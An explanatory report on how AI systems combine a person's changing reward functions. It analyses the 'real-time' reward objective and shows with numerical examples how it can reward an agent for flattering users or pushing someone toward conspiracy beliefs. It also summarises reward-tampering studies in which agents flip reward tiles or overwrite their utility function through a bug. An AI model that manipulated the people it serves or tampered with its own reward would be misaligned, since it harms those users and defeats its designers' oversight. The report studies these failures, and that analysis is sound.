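# Combining several reward functions over time in AI systems: real-time reward, its failures and the alternatives

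## What does it mean for an AI system to have several reward functions?

A reward function is a rule that scores each step an artificial agent takes, with higher numbers for better steps. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by acting and receiving these scores, designers usually choose one reward function and train the agent to get the highest total it can. One reward function may not be enough if a person's wishes change during the months an assistant works for them, if designers are unsure which of several rules captures what they want, or if the people who use a system disagree. The agent must still follow a single course of action, so its designers need a way to combine the reward functions. The obvious way is to score each step by the reward function in force at that time and add up the scores. This method can favour one course of action even when another is better by every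 reward function.

### The decision process

The standard model of an agent that acts over time is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* illustrates it with a robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. The robot's state is its battery charge, high or low. Its actions are to search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or, when the battery is low, return to base and recharge. Transition probabilities give the chance of each next state. Searching may drain a high battery to low, and it may drain a low battery completely, in which case someone has to rescue the robot. The reward is one point for each can and minus three for each rescue. "Markov" means that the transition probabilities depend only on the present state and action, so the state has to contain everything about the past that matters for the future.

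A policy specifies what the agent does in every situation it may meet. Which policy is best depends on the horizon, the number of steps over which the agent adds up reward. Suppose that searching brings in two cans on average and waiting brings in one. Searching on a high battery runs it down half the time, and searching on a low battery ends in a rescue half the time. With a low battery and one step left, the robot should wait, which earns 1 point. Searching would earn 2 points half the time and lose 3 to a rescue the other half, an average of −0.5, and recharging would earn nothing. With three steps left, waiting throughout earns 3 points. Recharging, then searching, then searching again if the battery is still high or waiting if it is low, earns 0 + 2 + 1.5 = 3.5 points on average, so the robot should recharge first.

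A discount factor can reverse the answer again. This is a number γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. The next reward counts in full, the one after it is multiplied by γ, the one after that by γ², and so on. At γ = 0.5, three waits are worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.75, while recharging first is worth 0 + 1 + 0.375 = 1.375. The totals in the rest of this section are undiscounted.

The model assumes that reward is a single number at each step and that the agent cannot change at will how the environment computes it. Sutton and Barto justify the second assumption on the grounds that the computation of reward defines the task, so it has to lie outside the agent's control. Both assumptions are easy to miss in the case of a can-collecting robot, but they are much less likely to hold when the reward comes from what people want.

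### Where several reward functions come from

People's preferences change over minutes as well as decades. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews the psychological and economic evidence. Hunger and arousal alter how impatient people are and how they weigh risks. When two rewards are both far off, people plan to wait for the later one, then switch to the immediate one as the moment of choice approaches. Choosing can also change preferences. People often come to value the chosen option more and the rejected one less, mostly when their initial preferences were weak or uncertain.

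If a user's reward function changes and an assistant misses the change, it keeps acting on the old one. *HorizonBench* (2026), a test of personalisation over long stretches of conversation, makes a user's reward for a reply depend on the user's current state, so a score based on an earlier state can rank the replies wrongly. The change can also be temporary. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) models recommendation algorithms in which the same person can be a different "type" from one session to the next, and each type has its own reward for the same piece of content.

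An AI system can also have several reward functions because its designers have one aim but don't know exactly which reward function describes it. Designers often infer a reward function from demonstrations, or from judgements about which of two runs went better. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) studies cases where this evidence is not enough to identify a single reward function. If the can robot's owner reports that Tuesday's run was at least as good as Monday's, then every reward function that gives Tuesday's run at least as high a total as Monday's remains a candidate. Further judgements can rule out some candidates, but many may still fit the evidence equally well. According to the paper, most existing methods then pick one of these arbitrarily and treat it as the true reward function.

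Disagreement between people is a third source. Developers of language models commonly ask human annotators which of two replies is better and fit one reward function to the answers. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out that when annotators hold conflicting views, this fitting aggregates their preferences, much as an election does. The paper shows that with unlimited data and no limit on the form of the reward function, the most widely used fitting method ranks replies by the Borda rule, a voting rule that here scores each reply by the probability that a random annotator prefers it to another reply chosen at random.

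Even a designer working alone may have several objectives, such as speed and safety. The usual model then gives each step a list of rewards, one per objective. As *Objective-Behavior Alignment* (2026) explains, these lists can't always rank one policy above another, since one may be faster and the other safer. Designers usually solve this by combining the rewards into a weighted sum, but small changes in the weights can drastically change behaviour.

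### Alice and the dynamic-reward decision process

A further difficulty when people's preferences change is that what the agent does today can affect what a person wants tomorrow. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this case. In its opening example, Alice, who has health problems, asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to disregard that instruction and help her order fast food. It is unclear whether the assistant should hold her to the first instruction or respect the second.

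The problem is worse if the developers trained the assistant to maximise Alice's future satisfaction. It may have learned in training that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than constantly encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up genuinely satisfied, but she might have been horrified by this outcome when she gave the first instruction.

The model is the dynamic-reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP. It has five parts:

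- a set S of states of the outside world;
- a set Θ of cognitive states, where a cognitive state θ is whatever in the person fixes how they would score the agent's actions at a given time, including beliefs and emotions as well as preferences;
- a set A of actions;
- a transition function T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ), which gives the probability of the next state of the world and the next cognitive state, given the present ones and the agent's action;
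- a reward function R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) for each cognitive state θ.

The fourth part lets the agent's actions change the person. The fifth departs further from the ordinary MDP, because each reward function can score any step, including steps the agent takes while another reward function is in force. Alice's first request depends on this. When she asks the assistant to refuse her later, she is using her present standards to judge evenings on which she will want a burger. Each of those evenings has two scores, one from her health-minded reward function and one from the reward function she has when she craves fast food.

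Alice's cognitive state could be treated as one more part of the state, like the battery's charge, with a single reward function that depends on it, as in an ordinary MDP. Carroll and colleagues argue that someone would still have to decide which Alice's evaluation to use, because a single reward function gives each evening only one number. If that number reflects the evaluation of Alice as she is that evening, the model loses the score her health-minded self gives the burger, and with it the content of her first request.

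What counts as a change of reward function is less clear. Carroll and colleagues informally define R_θ as the output of the best available reward-learning technique applied to the person in cognitive state θ. A technique that cannot distinguish a passing appetite from a settled taste will output a new reward function whenever the person gets hungry. They admit that counting this as a change is debatable, since someone who declines breakfast because they have just eaten has hardly changed their values. But they doubt that any technique will ever separate preferences cleanly from moods, beliefs and biases, and their model does not specify where to draw the line.

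The model also rests on two simplifying assumptions. First, the set Θ contains only cognitive states that Alice could reach under some policy, so "every reward function" means every one she might come to have. Second, the agent knows all the reward functions and how they change. Real systems have to learn these things, but the assumption helps the argument because any problems that remain in the model are not caused by ignorance about Alice.

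### Totals, objectives and ambiguity

To compare policies, fix one reward function and let it score every step. The total by one reward function is

EU_θ(π) = E_π [ R_θ(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R_θ(s₁, a₁, s₂) + … + R_θ(s_H₋₁, a_H₋₁, s_H) ],

where π is the policy, H is the horizon and E_π is the average over everything that may happen under π. The subscript θ stays the same from the first step to the last, even if the person changes along the way.

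In this example with invented numbers, the assistant serves Alice for four evenings. She is health-minded on the first two and craves fast food on the last two, whatever the assistant does. The health-minded reward function gives 1 for a refusal, −1 for a burger and −2 for a double burger. The craving reward function gives −1 for a refusal and 1 for a burger of either size. Both functions give −1 for a burger that goes to the wrong address and 0 for an evening on which the assistant does nothing.

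| Policy | Total by the health-minded reward function | Total by the craving reward function |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse every evening | 4 | −4 |
| Order a burger every evening | −4 | 4 |
| Order a double burger every evening | −8 | 4 |
| Do what Alice asks that evening | 0 | 0 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Send a burger to the wrong address every evening | −4 | −4 |

Refusing every evening is the best policy under the health-minded reward function, while ordering a burger every evening is among the best under the craving one. Carroll and colleagues call a DR-MDP normatively ambiguous when, as in this example, no single policy has the highest total under every reward function. If such a policy exists, it is a natural choice, but otherwise the designer has to make a value judgement.

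That judgement takes the form of an objective, which assigns a score U(ξ) to a whole trajectory ξ, the full record of states, cognitive states and actions. The agent then looks for the policy with the highest expected score. An objective may use one reward function throughout, or it may switch between them, as the real-time objective does when it scores each evening by the reward function Alice has that evening.

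Carroll and colleagues measure the agent's influence on the person against an inaction policy, in which the agent does nothing. This policy is the model's baseline for what would have happened without the agent. It is not always obvious which action counts as doing nothing. In another of their examples, a recommender system has to show its user something, so they treat showing ordinary news as inaction and concede that the choice is somewhat arbitrary.

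### Rejection by every reward function

A policy π is rejected by every reward function when some other available policy π′ has a higher total by each of them:

EU_θ(π′) > EU_θ(π) for every θ in Θ.

Two reward functions can disagree about which policy is best and still agree that a particular policy is worse than another. For example, both of Alice's reward functions give a higher total to doing nothing than to sending burgers to the wrong address. Despite this agreement, the problem as a whole is normatively ambiguous.

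A policy is jointly rejected only if a single alternative is better by all the reward functions. Consider the policy of doing what Alice asks each evening, which totals 0 by both reward functions. Refusing every evening is better by the health-minded reward function, and burgers every evening are better by the craving one. No policy in the example is better by both, because the two scores of any action never add up to more than zero. Doing what she asks is therefore a compromise that is not jointly rejected.

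The alternative must also be strictly better by each reward function. Work on multiple objectives normally uses a looser test. *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2026) says that one policy dominates another when it is at least as good on all objectives and strictly better on at least one. A policy that no other dominates is Pareto-efficient. In the table, ordinary burgers dominate double burgers because they score −4 against −8 in one column and tie at 4 in the other. But not every reward function rejects the double-burger policy, because no policy scores above 4 on craving. A policy that all the reward functions reject is therefore not Pareto-efficient, but a policy that is not Pareto-efficient may still escape rejection by some of them.

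We compare total scores over the whole horizon, so a low score on one step is little evidence of a bad choice. With three steps left, the can robot was right to recharge first, even though it earned nothing while recharging.

The significance of rejecting π in favor of π′ depends on where the reward functions came from. If they are competing guesses at the true aim and one of them is correct, π′ is better than π by the true aim, even though nobody knows which guess is correct. If they belong to different people, π′ is better by each person's standard. In Alice's case, π′ is better by the standards of every future self she could become.

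None of this requires a common scale, because the definition only compares totals from the same reward function. If all the health-minded scores were multiplied by a hundred, doing nothing would still beat the misdirected burgers by both reward functions. But an objective that adds Alice's score on Monday to her score on Thursday, after her reward function has changed, does need a common scale, because it treats the two numbers as if they measured the same thing. Carroll and colleagues note that philosophers and economists dispute whether such inter-temporal comparisons make sense.

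## How can adding up rewards over time favour what every reward function rejects?

The real-time objective adds up the scores that each step gets from the reward function in force at that step. For a trajectory ξ of H steps it is

U_RT(ξ) = R_θ₀(s₀, a₀) + R_θ₁(s₁, a₁) + … + R_θ_H₋₁(s_H₋₁, a_H₋₁),

where θₜ is the person's cognitive state at step t. (The formula omits the next state, on which a reward can also depend.) Unlike in the total by one reward function, the subscript θ can change from step to step, which is how the objective can come to favour a policy that every reward function rejects.

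### The appeal of real-time reward

The objective gives a sensible result over Alice's four evenings. Doing what she asks earns 1 point every evening, for a score of 4. Refusing every evening scores 0, because it gains two points on the evenings when she is health-minded and loses two on the evenings when she craves fast food. Ordering a burger every evening also scores 0, as does doing nothing. The assistant therefore follows Alice's wishes as they change, and nobody has to decide which of them are right.

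According to Carroll and colleagues, the intuition behind real-time reward is that only the present self's evaluation of a moment should count, because that self is the one living through it. Scoring everything by Alice's initial reward function would hold her to it even if she later changed her mind for good reasons.

The objective is also mathematically convenient. If the state includes Alice's cognitive state, the problem is an ordinary MDP, so the agent can score each step as soon as it ends and standard methods will find the best policy. Other objectives may need the state to include the whole history. For example, an assistant that scored every evening by Alice's final reward function could not score the first evening until it knew what that function would be.

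Feedback also often comes from users as they are at the moment they give it. Recommender systems commonly treat a click as a reward. In TAMER, a training method that Carroll and colleagues also discuss, a person rates an agent's behaviour as it happens. The developer of a chatbot could ask for a thumbs up or down after every reply. Carroll and colleagues argue that an agent trained to maximise the sum of such feedback is in effect maximising the real-time objective, whether or not its designers chose that objective. In practice the two match only approximately, because an exact match requires, among other things, that the agent have enough information about the user to reveal their cognitive state.

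This kind of feedback contains only one evaluation of each step. A click on Thursday doesn't show what the user would have thought of that recommendation on Monday, before their tastes changed.

### A policy that both reward functions reject

Carroll and colleagues give a small example in which the missing evaluations matter. The agent has two actions, inaction and influence, and the person has two possible reward functions. One, called "strict" here, gives 5 for inaction and 0 for influence. The other, called "generous" here, gives 25 for inaction and 20 for influence. The person has the generous function at the next step if the agent chooses influence, and the strict one if it chooses inaction.

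The example is abstract, but flattery would fit it. Flattering a user makes them rate everything 20 points higher. But whether or not they have been flattered, they would still score the assistant 5 points higher for leaving the flattery out.

The table follows the policy with the highest real-time score over ten steps, starting with the strict function in force.

| Step | Action | Function in force | Real-time score | Score by the strict function | Score by the generous function |
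|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Influence | Strict | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| 2 to 9, each | Influence | Generous | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 10 | Inaction | Generous | 25 | 5 | 25 |
| Total for this policy | | | 185 | 5 | 205 |
| Total for ten inactions | Inaction | Strict | 50 | 50 | 250 |

Constant inaction beats the influencing policy by 50 to 5 on the strict function and by 250 to 205 on the generous one. Both functions therefore rank the influencing policy below constant inaction, although its real-time score is more than three times as high. The influencing policy ends with an inaction only because there is no later step at which influence could increase the reward.

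Two steps are enough to produce the effect. In real time, influence followed by inaction scores 0 + 25 = 25, while two inactions score 10. Yet both reward functions score two inactions higher, the strict one by 10 to 5 and the generous one by 50 to 45.

Both reward functions give constant inaction the highest total, so a conflict between them does not explain this result. A designer who compared the totals could choose inaction without making a value judgement. But the influencing policy would look like a success to a developer who saw only the live ratings, because its ratings start at 0, jump to 20 and finish at 25, while inaction gets a steady 5.

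Researchers had studied the same sum before, mostly in work on agents that tamper with their own reward. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) observes that scoring each step by the current reward function gives an agent an incentive to influence that function. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want only diamonds there. Two tiles control whether each rock and each diamond counts as +1 or −1, and the agent can flip the values by standing on the tiles. An agent that maximises its observed reward sets both values to +1, then collects both rocks and diamonds.

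Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, prove a more general result about "hedonistic" agents, which judge each future step by the utility function (their term for a reward function) they will have at that step. If such an agent can rewrite its utility function at will, one of its best policies is always to choose a function that gives the maximum score to everything. In their example, an agent designed to find good chess moves discovers a bug in its text interface that lets it replace its utility function with the constant 1, so it no longer needs to win to get the maximum score.

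In both of these cases the outcome is bad by the original aim but not by the new reward function. With both values set to +1, collecting everything is optimal. The constant function gives every policy the same total, so it cannot rank any alternative above the one the agent chose. Calling either outcome a failure therefore requires treating the designers' intended function as the correct one. Carroll and colleagues' example does not require this, because the policy also does worse than an alternative under the reward function that the influence produces.

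Limiting the size of rewards would not prevent this. The hedonistic agent's utilities already lie between 0 and 1, and dividing the rewards in the flattery example by 25 puts them in the same range. The strict function then gives inaction 0.2 and influence 0, while the generous one gives inaction 1 and influence 0.8. This scaling does not change the best real-time policy.

### Where the extra points come from

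Carroll and colleagues attribute the result to the larger numbers that the generous function gives. The following derivation of the exact condition is not in their paper but needs only a little algebra.

The generous function scores each action 20 points higher than the strict function does. Call this difference c. Over H steps, the totals of any policy π are related by

EU_generous(π) = EU_strict(π) + cH.

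The added amount cH is the same for every policy, so the two functions rank all policies in the same order. In the table, c = 20 and H = 10, so each total under the generous function is 200 higher than the total under the strict one.

The real-time objective adds c only at the steps where the generous function is in force. Let N(π) be the expected number of such steps under π. The expected real-time score is then

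E_π[U_RT] = EU_strict(π) + c · N(π).

The agent can't change H, but it can change N(π). For constant inaction, N is 0 and the score is 50. For nine influences followed by an inaction, N is 9 and the score is 5 + 180 = 185. The influencing policy loses 45 points by either reward function, but gains 180 from the steps on which the person marks more generously.

The same calculation works for a single step. Choosing influence over inaction loses 5 points now, whichever reward function is in force, and adds c points at the next step. Influence therefore gives a higher total at every step except the last if c is greater than 5. If c is exactly 5, the totals are equal, and if c is below 5, inaction gives the higher total. If influence works only with probability p, and the agent discounts the next reward by γ, the condition becomes pγc > 5. With c = 20 and no discounting, influence that succeeded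 one time in three would still give a higher total than inaction.

Maximising real-time reward can also give an agent an incentive to delay a change in the reward function. Suppose that a person who learns more about a subject becomes harder to please and scores every answer 20 points lower. The agent would then accept a loss of up to 20 points, by the person's standards both before and after learning, to delay the learning by one step.

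With only one reward function, the constant would have no effect on which policies are optimal. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) notes that shifting a reward function by a constant leaves its set of optimal policies unchanged. *Relative Value Learning* (2026) proves that, for discounted reward without a time limit, adding (1 − γ)c to every reward raises the value of every state by c and leaves the differences between actions unchanged. With γ = 0.9, 2 extra points at each step make every state worth 20 points more. Without discounting, the optimal policies also stay the same if the number of steps is fixed and the agent cannot change it. If the agent could lengthen the run, a positive constant would reward it for carrying on.

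Multiplying a reward function by a positive number is also harmless on its own, as *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* notes, but it can distort the real-time objective just as much. Suppose the alternative function is the strict function multiplied by five, so it gives 25 for inaction and 0 for influence. Over ten steps, the best real-time policy now alternates between the two actions, starting with influence. Each influence earns nothing but makes the following inaction worth 25 instead of 5. The policy's real-time score is 125, against 50 for constant inaction. Yet both functions reject it, because its total is 25 against 50 by the strict function and 125 against 250 by the multiplied one.

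The real-time objective thus depends on numbers that don't affect what any single reward function recommends. These numbers can also be hard to learn. Judgements about which of two equally long runs went better would be the same for any value of c, because a constant adds the same amount to both. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) works out more generally which changes to a reward function would leave a given type of data unchanged.

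The developers still have to fix a value of c, if only by a convention about what counts as zero. If they decide that inaction scores 0 by both functions, then influence scores −5 by both, c disappears and the agent does nothing. If they keep the original numbers, the agent influences the person nine times out of ten. Direct ratings would supply a value for c, but the 20 points would stand for something real only if ratings from different times could be compared.

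The objective goes wrong in this example because the weight on each reward function changes from step to step. The function in force has a weight of 1 and the other has a weight of 0, and the agent's actions determine which function is in force. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) proves that a policy that is optimal for two reward functions is also optimal for any fixed non-negative combination of them, so this could not happen with fixed weights.

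### The same failure without influence

Changing weights can cause trouble even when the agent has no control over them, and reward functions often change without the agent's influence. Kanwal and Tran review evidence that adolescents are especially sensitive to novelty and social approval, while older adults care more about emotional stability and close relationships. Moral judgements may shift too. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) warns that applications of AI alignment often rely on people's preferences at one point in time and overlook how these might change.

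The next example is made up for this report and has two steps. An early reward function applies at the first step and a late one at the second, whatever the agent does. The agent can choose action x, action y or inaction at each step.

| Action | Score by the early function | Score by the late function |
|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | −3 |
| y | −3 | 1 |
| Inaction | 0 | 0 |

The real-time objective favours x at the first step, which scores 1 by the early function, and y at the second, which scores 1 by the late function. The real-time score is 2, the highest possible. But the same two actions total 1 − 3 = −2 by the early function and −3 + 1 = −2 by the late function. Doing nothing at both steps totals 0 by each function, so both rank x followed by y below doing nothing.

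In a person's life, x is something they enjoy now but will later regret more than they enjoyed it. They also enjoy y when it comes, though their earlier self would have dreaded it. The objective counts the enjoyment of both but leaves out the regret and the dread, because each belongs to a reward function that is not active when the action is taken.

A difference in scale cannot explain this case. Both functions give 0 to inaction and range from −3 to 1, so there is no constant like c for the agent to collect. The best choice is x at both steps under the early function, but y at both steps under the late one. The problem is normatively ambiguous, yet under both functions the real-time choice is worse than doing nothing.

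Suppose each action earns a points under the reward function in force and loses b points under the other, and each function is in force for half of a run of 2n steps. The real-time score is 2na, while the total under each function is n(a − b). Inaction is therefore better under both functions whenever b is greater than a. The gap between the real-time score and these totals grows with the length of the run. If a is 1, b is 3 and the function changes after five of ten steps, the real-time score is 10 and the total under each function is −10.

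Alice's four evenings lie exactly on the boundary, since doing what she asks totals 0 by both of her reward functions. Suppose instead that the assistant refuses on the first two evenings and orders double burgers on the last two. The real-time score is still 4, because her craving reward function gives 1 to a burger of either size. But the total by her health-minded function falls to −2, while the craving total stays at 0. A single ordinary burger and three evenings of inaction would total −1 by the health-minded function and 1 by the craving function, which is better by both. The real-time objective therefore gives the same score to doing what Alice asks, which is a reasonable compromise, and to a policy that both of her reward functions rank below another available option.

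The agent in these examples has the real-time objective and can know from the start that its reward function will change. It plans x and then y as a single course of action and has no reason to revise that plan. In the rocks-and-diamonds grid, by contrast, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues describe an agent that plans at each moment by its current reward function alone. That agent may spend several steps moving rocks into the goal area and then, once its reward function has changed, take them out to make room for diamonds.

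Preventing influence would not solve this problem either. Carroll and colleagues consider a version of the real-time objective that allows only policies under which the person's reward function develops as it would without the agent. They describe real-time reward as plausible once influence is no longer a concern. The restriction works in the flattery example, since it rules out every policy that influences the person before the last step. But it rules out nothing in the x and y example, where the reward function changes in the same way under every policy, so the objective still favours x followed by y.

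The example depends on each reward function scoring steps outside its own time. If the early function gave 0 to everything after the change, and the late function gave 0 to everything before it, then x followed by y would total 1 under each function, and no other policy would score higher under either. The real-time score would be the sum of the two totals. Counting only the present self's evaluation is therefore safe when a person's other selves have no stake in the present step. Alice's case is different because her first request was about later evenings.

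## Is it ever right to override reward functions that all agree?

The numbers from the flattery example also fit a case where influence looks right. Suppose the influence is a weekly therapy session for someone with depression, and its effect lasts one week. While depressed, the patient scores a week with a session at 0 and a free week, one without a session, at 5, because sessions are tiring. In the week after a session, the patient scores either kind of week 20 points higher, so a week with another session scores 20 and a free week 25. As with flattery, nine weeks with sessions followed by a free week have a real-time score of 185, against 50 for ten free weeks. Yet the depressed and recovered reward functions both give the ten free weeks the higher total, so maximizing either one would rule out a treatment that most people would want.

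### The case for the real-time objective

If the numbers measure how well the patient feels, treatment makes the first week worse and each of the other nine better. A total from a single reward function leaves this out because it holds the patient's mood fixed. The depressed function's total of 5 is for a patient who has nine sessions and stays depressed throughout, and the recovered function's total of 250 is for one who stays well without any treatment. Neither case can happen, and only the real-time scores, 185 and 50, add up feelings the patient would actually have.

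In *Prudence for Changing Selves*, Bykvist (2006) defends a similar idea about whole lives. His example is someone who will prefer to be unmarried if they marry, and married if they don't. He argues that what is prudent for you depends on how you feel about a life while you are leading it, not on how you would have felt about a life you never led. If we extended this principle from whole lives to single weeks, only the scores that the real-time objective adds up would count.

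The objective also requires comparing the feelings of different selves, but people do this all the time. In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines choosing between a party and an evening at home with *King Lear*. He would never regret either choice. He concludes that if he would be only mildly glad to have gone to the party but very glad to have stayed at home, reading gives him the better evening. To reach that conclusion, he has to compare the gladness of two possible Parfits, only one of whom will exist.

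A defender of the objective can add that people misjudge their own interests. The online essay *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* lists three ways this happens. People may be misinformed about the consequences, including how they will feel, unfairly discount attitudes they will have later, or neglect some of the feelings they have now. A depressed patient who refuses therapy because they can't imagine feeling better makes the first kind of mistake.

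### Agreement as a judgement

Carroll and colleagues reply that a person's reward functions should already reflect any comparison between that person's selves. If the functions agree, an AI system should respect the person's autonomy and not make the comparison again on their behalf.

This reply treats a score as a considered judgement of a step, including what the step does to the person. A patient who understood the treatment would then score a session above a free week, because it makes this week 5 points worse but the next week 20 points better. The agreement against treatment would disappear. The flattery example has the same numbers, but a user who knows that flattery will make them easier to please, and still scores it 5 points lower, has decided that the change is not worth 5 points.

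Carroll and colleagues' model allows both readings, because they leave open whether a reward function represents preferences, well-being or something else. Their informal definition is about how a person would currently evaluate any step, which fits the second reading better. Real reward-learning methods would probably produce a mixture of the two, so there is reason to check what the scores mean before treating agreement between reward functions as the person's final judgment.

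Appeals to autonomy are harder to interpret when a person changes. In *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2021) writes that philosophers had hardly considered what changing preferences mean for autonomy. Respecting one of Alice's selves means overruling another if they disagree, but the assistant can respect all of them at once if they agree.

The changed person's opinion is also unusually good evidence here. Pettigrew discusses a worry that L. A. Paul and Sunstein raised about nudges, which are small interventions that steer people's choices. People asked afterwards whether a nudge was legitimate may approve only because it changed their values. The flattered user, by contrast, still scores flattery below inaction, even though flattery has raised all their scores.

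Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that someone could instead read their example as a reason to doubt that agreement between reward functions is enough to determine what an AI system should do. They side with the judgement that the person's reward functions share because that outcome seems more acceptable to them.

### Does a life go better when the sum is higher?

The real-time objective assumes that the value of a stretch of life is the sum of the values of its moments. Parfit argues against this with an imaginary addictive drug. Someone offers you an injection that will make you wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another, and you will always have enough of the drug to satisfy it. Neither the desire nor the injection is pleasant or painful, provided that you get the dose within an hour. You would rather not become addicted, and you would always regret it if you did,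 but these desires are weaker than the morning cravings.

A theory that adds up satisfied desires implies that the injection benefits you. If each day's satisfied craving counts for 10 points and each day's regret for −1, a year of addiction adds 3,285 points. Parfit finds this implausible, since you reject the addiction both before and after it begins. He says countless real cases have the same structure.

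One possible repair is to ignore any desire the person would prefer not to have. Parfit points out that this would also exclude the desire to be rid of a severe pain, because someone in pain would prefer not to have that desire either, so the repaired theory would imply that great pain can't be bad for you. He thinks it better to count only "global" preferences, which concern a whole life or some part of it considered as a whole. The addict's global preference is to be free of the drug.

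The drug case closely matches the flattery example if rewards measure the strength of desires. It is weaker if they measure felt well-being, because Parfit stipulates that the injections feel neither good nor bad. Another of his cases applies either way. He compares fifty years of extremely high quality with a life that is barely worth living but goes on indefinitely. If each extra day adds a little value, the longer life eventually has the higher total, but Parfit doesn't believe it would be the better life.

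This objection also applies to Carroll and colleagues. All their objectives rely on sums of reward, and they say they implicitly accept additivity. The total from a single reward function is also a sum over steps, so it may differ from the person's global preference about the whole run. Someone who rejects sums altogether could use neither the real-time score of 185 nor the totals of 5 and 205 to decide whether flattery is acceptable.

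Global preferences don't settle every case. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* adapts an example from the philosopher Richard Arneson. A happily married philosopher with good friends and a love of mountain biking can take a pill that replaces all his desires with a passion for reading science. He prefers not to take it. If he did, he would abandon his family and career, but he would be even more satisfied with his life and glad he had taken the pill.

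The essay argues that forcing the pill on him would be worse for him, because it would frustrate the attitudes he has in order to satisfy attitudes that would otherwise never exist. It recommends the "preference-affecting" view that satisfying a preference is good but creating a new satisfied preference has no value in itself. In one version, only attitudes that already exist count. This would rule out flattery, which the strict function ranks below inaction. It would also rule out therapy if the depressed patient's present scores were the only attitudes available, which is a serious drawback.

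### Can different selves use the same scale?

The second assumption is that 20 points from one self are worth as much as 20 points from another. Carroll and colleagues take no position on whether such comparisons make sense. They argue that even if the comparisons do make sense, an AI system could rely on them only if reward learning were accurate enough.

In their example, an AI system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy theories. Bob's natural reward function gives 10 for leaving him alone and −100 for showing him conspiracy theories. The reward function he would acquire gives −100 for leaving him alone and 100 for showing him conspiracy theories. Over ten steps, showing him conspiracy theories every time has a real-time score of −100 + 9 × 100 = 800, while always leaving him alone scores 10 × 10 = 100.

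A defender of the real-time objective could say that if the change were so bad for Bob, his natural self would give it a lower score. His score for the first step would have to fall below −800 to prevent the influence. If it fell to −801, the conspiracy theorist could raise each of his own scores from 100 to 101, which would bring the total for influence back up to 108. Natural Bob would then have to respond with a score below −809, and so on. Carroll and colleagues describe this as strategic voting between selves and note that the scores never settle. The longer the horizon, the lower natural Bob's first score has to be.

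This regress shows that a common scale can't come from scores that each self adjusts to get the outcome it wants. A common scale may still exist, though. If we had an independent measure of how Bob feels at different times, it would end the bidding.

The flattery example has no bidding war because both selves want the same thing. The strict self could stop the influence by scoring the first flattery below −135 instead of 0, and the generous self could do so by scoring everything 20 points lower. Under the real-time objective, honest scores therefore lead to an outcome that either self could avoid by misreporting.

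### Why comparisons don't reveal the constant

The real-time score in that example depends on the constant c, the 20-point gap between the two functions. Comparisons of equally long runs can't reveal c. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* works out what such comparisons can establish when runs are endless and a factor γ discounts later rewards.

Let Φ be any function that assigns a number to each state and has the same value k in every starting state. "Potential shaping" replaces the reward R(s, a, s′) with

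R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

When the discounted rewards of a run are added up, the γΦ(s′) from each step cancels the −Φ(s) from the next, leaving only −Φ(s₀) = −k from the shaping. This is the same for every run, so the shaping doesn't change which run a person prefers. The paper proves that it also doesn't change a person's preferences between gambles over runs, or how often a person with a standard pattern of random errors picks the worse run.

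The simplest case is a constant Φ. If γ = 0.9 and Φ is −200 in every state, shaping adds 0.9 × (−200) + 200 = 20 points to every step. The strict and generous functions would then differ by exactly 20 points per step, and comparing complete runs could not distinguish them.

This ambiguity is harmless with one reward function, but the cancellation fails when the reward function changes partway through. Suppose the generous function takes over permanently after m steps. The real-time objective counts the extra 20 points only from then on, and their discounted sum is 200γᵐ. This is 180 if the change comes after one step and about 70 if it comes after ten. The agent gains by causing the change sooner, although the data don't support the extra points.

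Other data could determine the constant for each self. The paper proves that comparisons between stretches of different lengths, including an empty stretch, determine the reward for every possible step if the pattern of errors is known. Under the standard error model, a person prefers a single step worth R to no step with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βR)), where β measures how consistently they choose the better option. If β is 0.1, this probability is 62% for a step worth 5 points and 92% for a step worth 25.

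Even this would not put two selves on one scale, because the probability depends only on the product βR. A self with β = 0.5 that values the step at 5 points would also choose it 92% of the time, so the method can't distinguish a more decisive self from a happier one. The method also assigns 0 to the empty stretch for both selves. This assumes that "nothing" is worth the same to each of them, which is part of what the comparison was meant to test.

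### Does a single reward function solve the problem?

Replacing the several reward functions with a single one, by making the cognitive state θ part of the state, doesn't avoid these difficulties. As Alice's case showed, someone must still decide whose evaluation that function uses. Carroll and colleagues consider two interpretations of this proposal.

On the first interpretation, the single reward function scores each step by the cognitive state at that step, which is the real-time objective again. The choice of state is also arbitrary, because every step has a cognitive state before it and another after it. In the flattery example, scoring by the later state would give 20 to every influence and 5 to every inaction. The best policy would then influence the person at all ten steps, including the last, for a score of 200. On the second interpretation, the model doesn't specify how the reward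 should depend on θ, so the designers still have to choose an objective.

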